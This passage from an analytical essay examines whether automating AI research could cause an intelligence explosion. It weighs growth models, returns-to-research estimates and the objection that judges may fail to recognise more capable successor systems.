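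Judging affects both conditions. If the judge's correlation halves every round, the gains in the noisy-selection model add up to 2.0, so shortening the rounds can't produce a singularity. If the correlation is 0.4/n, the gains have no upper limit, and a singularity remains possible if the rounds shorten fast enough. Judging also takes time. If every successor needs at least a week of trials, no more than 52 rounds fit into a year, which rules out a singularity. This is little comfort, since 52 gains of 10% would still multiply capability by about 140 in a year. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even at ten times its present speed.

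Trials may get longer as progress continues. As in the chess example, the smaller the gains become, the more tests the judge needs to confirm them.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that testing can speed up too. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so further improvements could keep shortening them. Ord partly accepts this but thinks it very unlikely that the time per generation can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving the way developers train models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology may take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while generations get shorter, settle into a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

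Ord also raises a point close to the recognition objection. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can verify the answer. He writes that performance may plateau in areas with no clear way to rate the output, even with unlimited computing power. AI could then become enormously more efficient without overtaking people at everything.

### Research effort and the September 2026 warning

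The economic models explain where a value of s might come from. One that Ord discusses, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. λ is at most 1, and usually less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. β is positive because researchers find the easiest ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, L is the available computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it. The exponent of A then becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth leads to a singularity if λ is greater than β.

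This model has no separate term for judging. A judge that is equally weak at every level would lower δ, which slows growth without changing its shape. A judge that gets worse as A grows would change the shape. For example, suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that s = 1.2. If the fraction of potential gains that the judge captures halves every time A grows eightfold, s falls by 1/3, from 1.2 to about 0.87. Progress would then continue indefinitely, but more slowly than exponentially.

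A group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has since made the best-known case that returns are high enough. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper of 28 September 2026. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more, because many copies of an AI system can run in parallel. These would help build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. The group says preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks.

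董 reports the paper's figures in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The paper relies on historical studies of three areas of AI research, which put the returns to research effort at about 1.2 to 1.9. These returns are roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI did all the research and the returns stayed this high, progress could be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

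How quickly growth accelerates varies widely across the range from 1.2 to 1.9. With a fixed amount of computing power and returns of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, so a tenfold acceleration requires about 20 doublings. With returns of 1.9, each doubling takes 28% less time, and seven doublings are enough. Growth accelerates only if returns are above 1. If worse judging reduced returns by a fifth, 1.9 would become 1.52, but 1.2 would become 0.96, and growth would not accelerate.

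The paper does not treat an explosion as certain. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that it lists limits on computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and long training runs as things that could prevent one. The list does not include judging separately, although judging is part of automating research and one reason training runs are long.

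The historical estimates already include whatever researchers lost by backing the wrong ideas, so it would be wrong to subtract these losses again. But in those years people were judging systems they could mostly outperform, so the estimates can't show whether judging will get harder once the systems are better than the judges. Will Pearson, a forum reader, made a similar objection in a March 2025 comment on Eth and Davidson's paper. He expected that software would overfit to the measures it received if no people evaluated it.

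### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier case for an explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the rate of change in intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of this effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom expected the effort to rise as the system began to work on itself. He also argued that recalcitrance might be low, because developers could run a finished system on more hardware or give it far more to read, and because a weak system might need only one more insight to become very strong. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of change of I is proportional to I², which leads to a singularity.

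Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the history of computing contradicts the claim about falling recalcitrance, which Bostrom had supported by supposing that computers doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on labour and capital. Drug research shows a similar decline. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

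Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are deeper and harder to fool. Having AI systems do the research does not change this, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain. He expects bottlenecks too, because a single step that stays slow limits the whole process. Fast growth also often stops. A famous 1960 model closely fitted the growth of the world's population, yet it projected an infinite population by 2026.

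These are good reasons to doubt that growth would continue for long at the highest rates, but they do not show that it couldn't start. Even if each fish is harder to catch than the last, the catch can accelerate as long as each one caught adds enough new anglers. Returns above 1 mean this, because they already allow for the increasing difficulty. Thorstad could answer that such estimates cover only one part of the curve. He makes the same complaint about Chalmers, who supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Ord agrees that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will lead to a singularity, and the same is true of evidence of diminishing returns.

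Thorstad further argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study in which programs' ratings in chess and Go rose linearly while the computation they used grew exponentially. Ord has a strong reply to the chess example, which is that such ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is linear in points and exponential in the odds of winning. This reply does not cover Thorstad's other examples, such as weather forecasting and predicting oil reserves.

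Thorstad wrote in 2024 that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". The September 2026 paper makes that claim hard to maintain, but informed people still reject the hypothesis. Ramez Naam, for example, estimated from trends in AI progress that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself (*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, 2026, published the day before that paper). If the threshold is k = 1, this puts k at about 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, feedback would add only about 11% to 25% to the progress that people make anyway.

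The historical estimates in the September 2026 paper are above the threshold, while Naam's is far below it. They measure different things, but such a wide gap suggests that the available data cannot settle the matter. Naam himself asks for better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, but he argues that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. If AI caused most of that speedup, it is hard to reconcile with such a weak feedback loop, though it is still far from a runaway. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, stayed agnostic and doubted that the answer matters much in practice. He expects AI to look "godlike" by 2040 either way.

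### Limits from hardware, data and the outside world

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used Bostrom's fraction to reach the opposite conclusion. If recalcitrance is constant and effort rises with intelligence, growth is exponential. But recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence, for instance because a system makes the easy discoveries first. If effort and recalcitrance rise in proportion, their ratio stays the same and intelligence grows only linearly.

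To find out which is more realistic, Benthall examined prediction, which nearly every intelligent task requires. An ideal predictor starts with prior beliefs and updates them as data arrive. It can improve in four ways:

1. It can calculate its updates more accurately, until they are perfect.
2. It can calculate them faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
3. It can start with better prior beliefs. Benthall says it can't choose these intelligently, because a prior is by definition whatever bias it did not learn from data.
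4. It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

He concludes that a system will not improve very much by rewriting its own code, and that further improvement depends on how easily it can get hardware and data.

Benthall's argument differs from the recognition objection because he grants that a system can recognise improvements by trying out new algorithms and keeping those that are provably faster or do better on benchmark tests. In his account, the system is limited because it runs out of things to improve.

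His claim about prior beliefs is too strong when selection is taken into account. A single predictor can't improve its prior without data, but a judge can give several predictors with different priors the same data and keep the one that predicts best. Developers do something similar when they compare network designs. The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but nobody knows how far today's systems are from them. Developers also keep buying chips and collecting data, so a system working inside a company isn't limited to the hardware and data it started with.

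The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made a more general argument against closed systems in a 2012 reply to Chalmers. He argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through senses and actions, so a mind isolated like a brain in a vat could not make itself superhumanly intelligent. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

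Heylighen and the recognition objection both assume that a mind needs something outside itself to correct it. As Ashby's account of information showed, this is true for questions about the outside world but not for chess, which AlphaZero mastered by playing only against itself. AI companies also look more like Heylighen's network than like a brain in a vat. His argument is therefore mainly about how an explosion could happen, and gives little reason to doubt that a company with laboratories and customers could produce one.

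### An explosion nobody could observe

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could explode. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a single number, the measure of goal achievement across many environments that he developed with Shane Legg, but he questions what a rise in this number would mean and whether anyone could observe it.

Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world. If its computers speed up everything in that world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the real world seems to slow down. Outside observers soon find events too fast to follow. Slow-motion recordings help for a while, but an advanced society would probably compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and suggests that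 an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing it as one.

This sounds like the recognition objection, but Hutter expects the programs to keep improving even though no observer could recognise the improvement. Competition for computing resources would select the more intelligent programs, which would then spread. But success in this competition may not require general intelligence. Hutter himself notes that bacteria are very good at surviving and replicating. An outside observer could also give the programs a problem whose answer is easy to check, instead of just watching the noise.

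Hutter's measure of intelligence runs from 0 to 1, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs unlimited computation, has the highest value. Intelligence therefore has an upper bound on this scale, just as nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly. Whether the bound rules out an explosion depends partly on the scale. An agent that rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875 gains less each time. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same agent goes from 2 to 4 to 8, which looks like exponential growth. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but adds that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives.

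Changing the scale does not make it any easier for a judge to tell two nearly perfect agents apart.

Hutter also thought an explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Eth and Davidson think it is plausible, and argue that software alone could bring faster and faster progress after AI takes over the research. The disagreement depends mostly on how much more efficient AI software can become, which none of them can know.

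### What the recognition objection adds to diminishing returns

The noisy-selection model shows how closely the recognition objection resembles diminishing returns. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the average gain per round is about

2.5 × ρ × σ.

σ shrinks when good ideas become harder to find, and ρ shrinks when the judge gets worse. Halving either has the same effect on growth, so a curve of true capability over time can't show which one caused a slowdown. A critic who fits such a curve, as Naam does, measures their combined effect.

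An experiment can test whether a slowdown comes from weak judging or a shortage of ideas by giving the loop a better judge and seeing whether the gains recover. Qi and colleagues compared a model's own verdicts with true labels and found signs of both causes, whereas the slowdown in MetaRSI seemed to come from a shortage of ideas.

The objection goes beyond diminishing returns in three ways, the most important being that bad judging can go undetected. A shortage of ideas shows up in the measured scores, but if a system's judge is failing, its scores might show an explosion that isn't happening.

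The objection also predicts a change at a particular level of intelligence. Ideas tend to get harder to find gradually, so past trends give some guidance. If the objection is right, judging might work well until the candidates are more intelligent than the best available judge, and then get worse quickly. Data from before that point would give little warning, which makes the objection harder to refute with today's growth figures but also means those figures can't support it.

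Finally, the two problems have different remedies. More researchers can make up for scarcer ideas, at least for a time, but not for a judge with a consistent bias, as a comparison of 100 candidates with two million suggests. Such a judge needs an external check or a better test. In this respect the objection is closer to Thorstad's bottlenecks, since one step that nobody can speed up or improve limits all the others. It differs from Benthall's and Heylighen's arguments because access to the world is not enough to solve the problem. A system may have plenty of data and still be unable to tell which results are reliable.

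### Growth that needs little judgement

Some arguments for very fast progress don't require anyone to recognise a superior mind. The simplest relies on copying. If one AI system can do the work of a good researcher, a company can copy it, confirm that the copies are identical by comparing the files, and run as many as its chips allow. Much of the argument in the September 2026 paper depends on copying.

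Recognising faster hardware doesn't require any new judgement about minds either, because the same program gives the same answers sooner and a clock can measure the difference. Improvements in software efficiency are nearly as easy to judge when the new version is supposed to do the same work with less computation, although testing both versions on a sample of tasks may miss a skill that the new one has lost.

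Scaling up an established method takes a little more judgement. A developer who trains a larger network this way can often predict roughly how much its error will fall, and only has to notice if the run goes wrong. But the returns diminish. If each doubling of computation cuts the error by 5%, a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 40%. And a larger model with a lower error on the training task is not necessarily better at research.

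*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions driven by software alone, by software and chip technology, and by software, chip technology and chip production. The feedback loops that involve chips depend less on judging how intelligent a system is, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and power use, and a second factory can make the same chips as the first. However, factories take years to build. The software loop has the shortest generations, but it is also the most vulnerable to errors of judgement when the goal is a more intelligent system rather than a cheaper one.

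Ord calls growth in efficiency a "labour explosion", because it produces more work from minds of the same quality. This could still transform the world. Millions of copies of a good researcher could make ten years' progress in one year with no better judgement than people have now, provided they could run the necessary experiments. But growth in efficiency would not by itself produce a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. To produce one, the copies would have to design more capable successors and find out which of them really were more capable.
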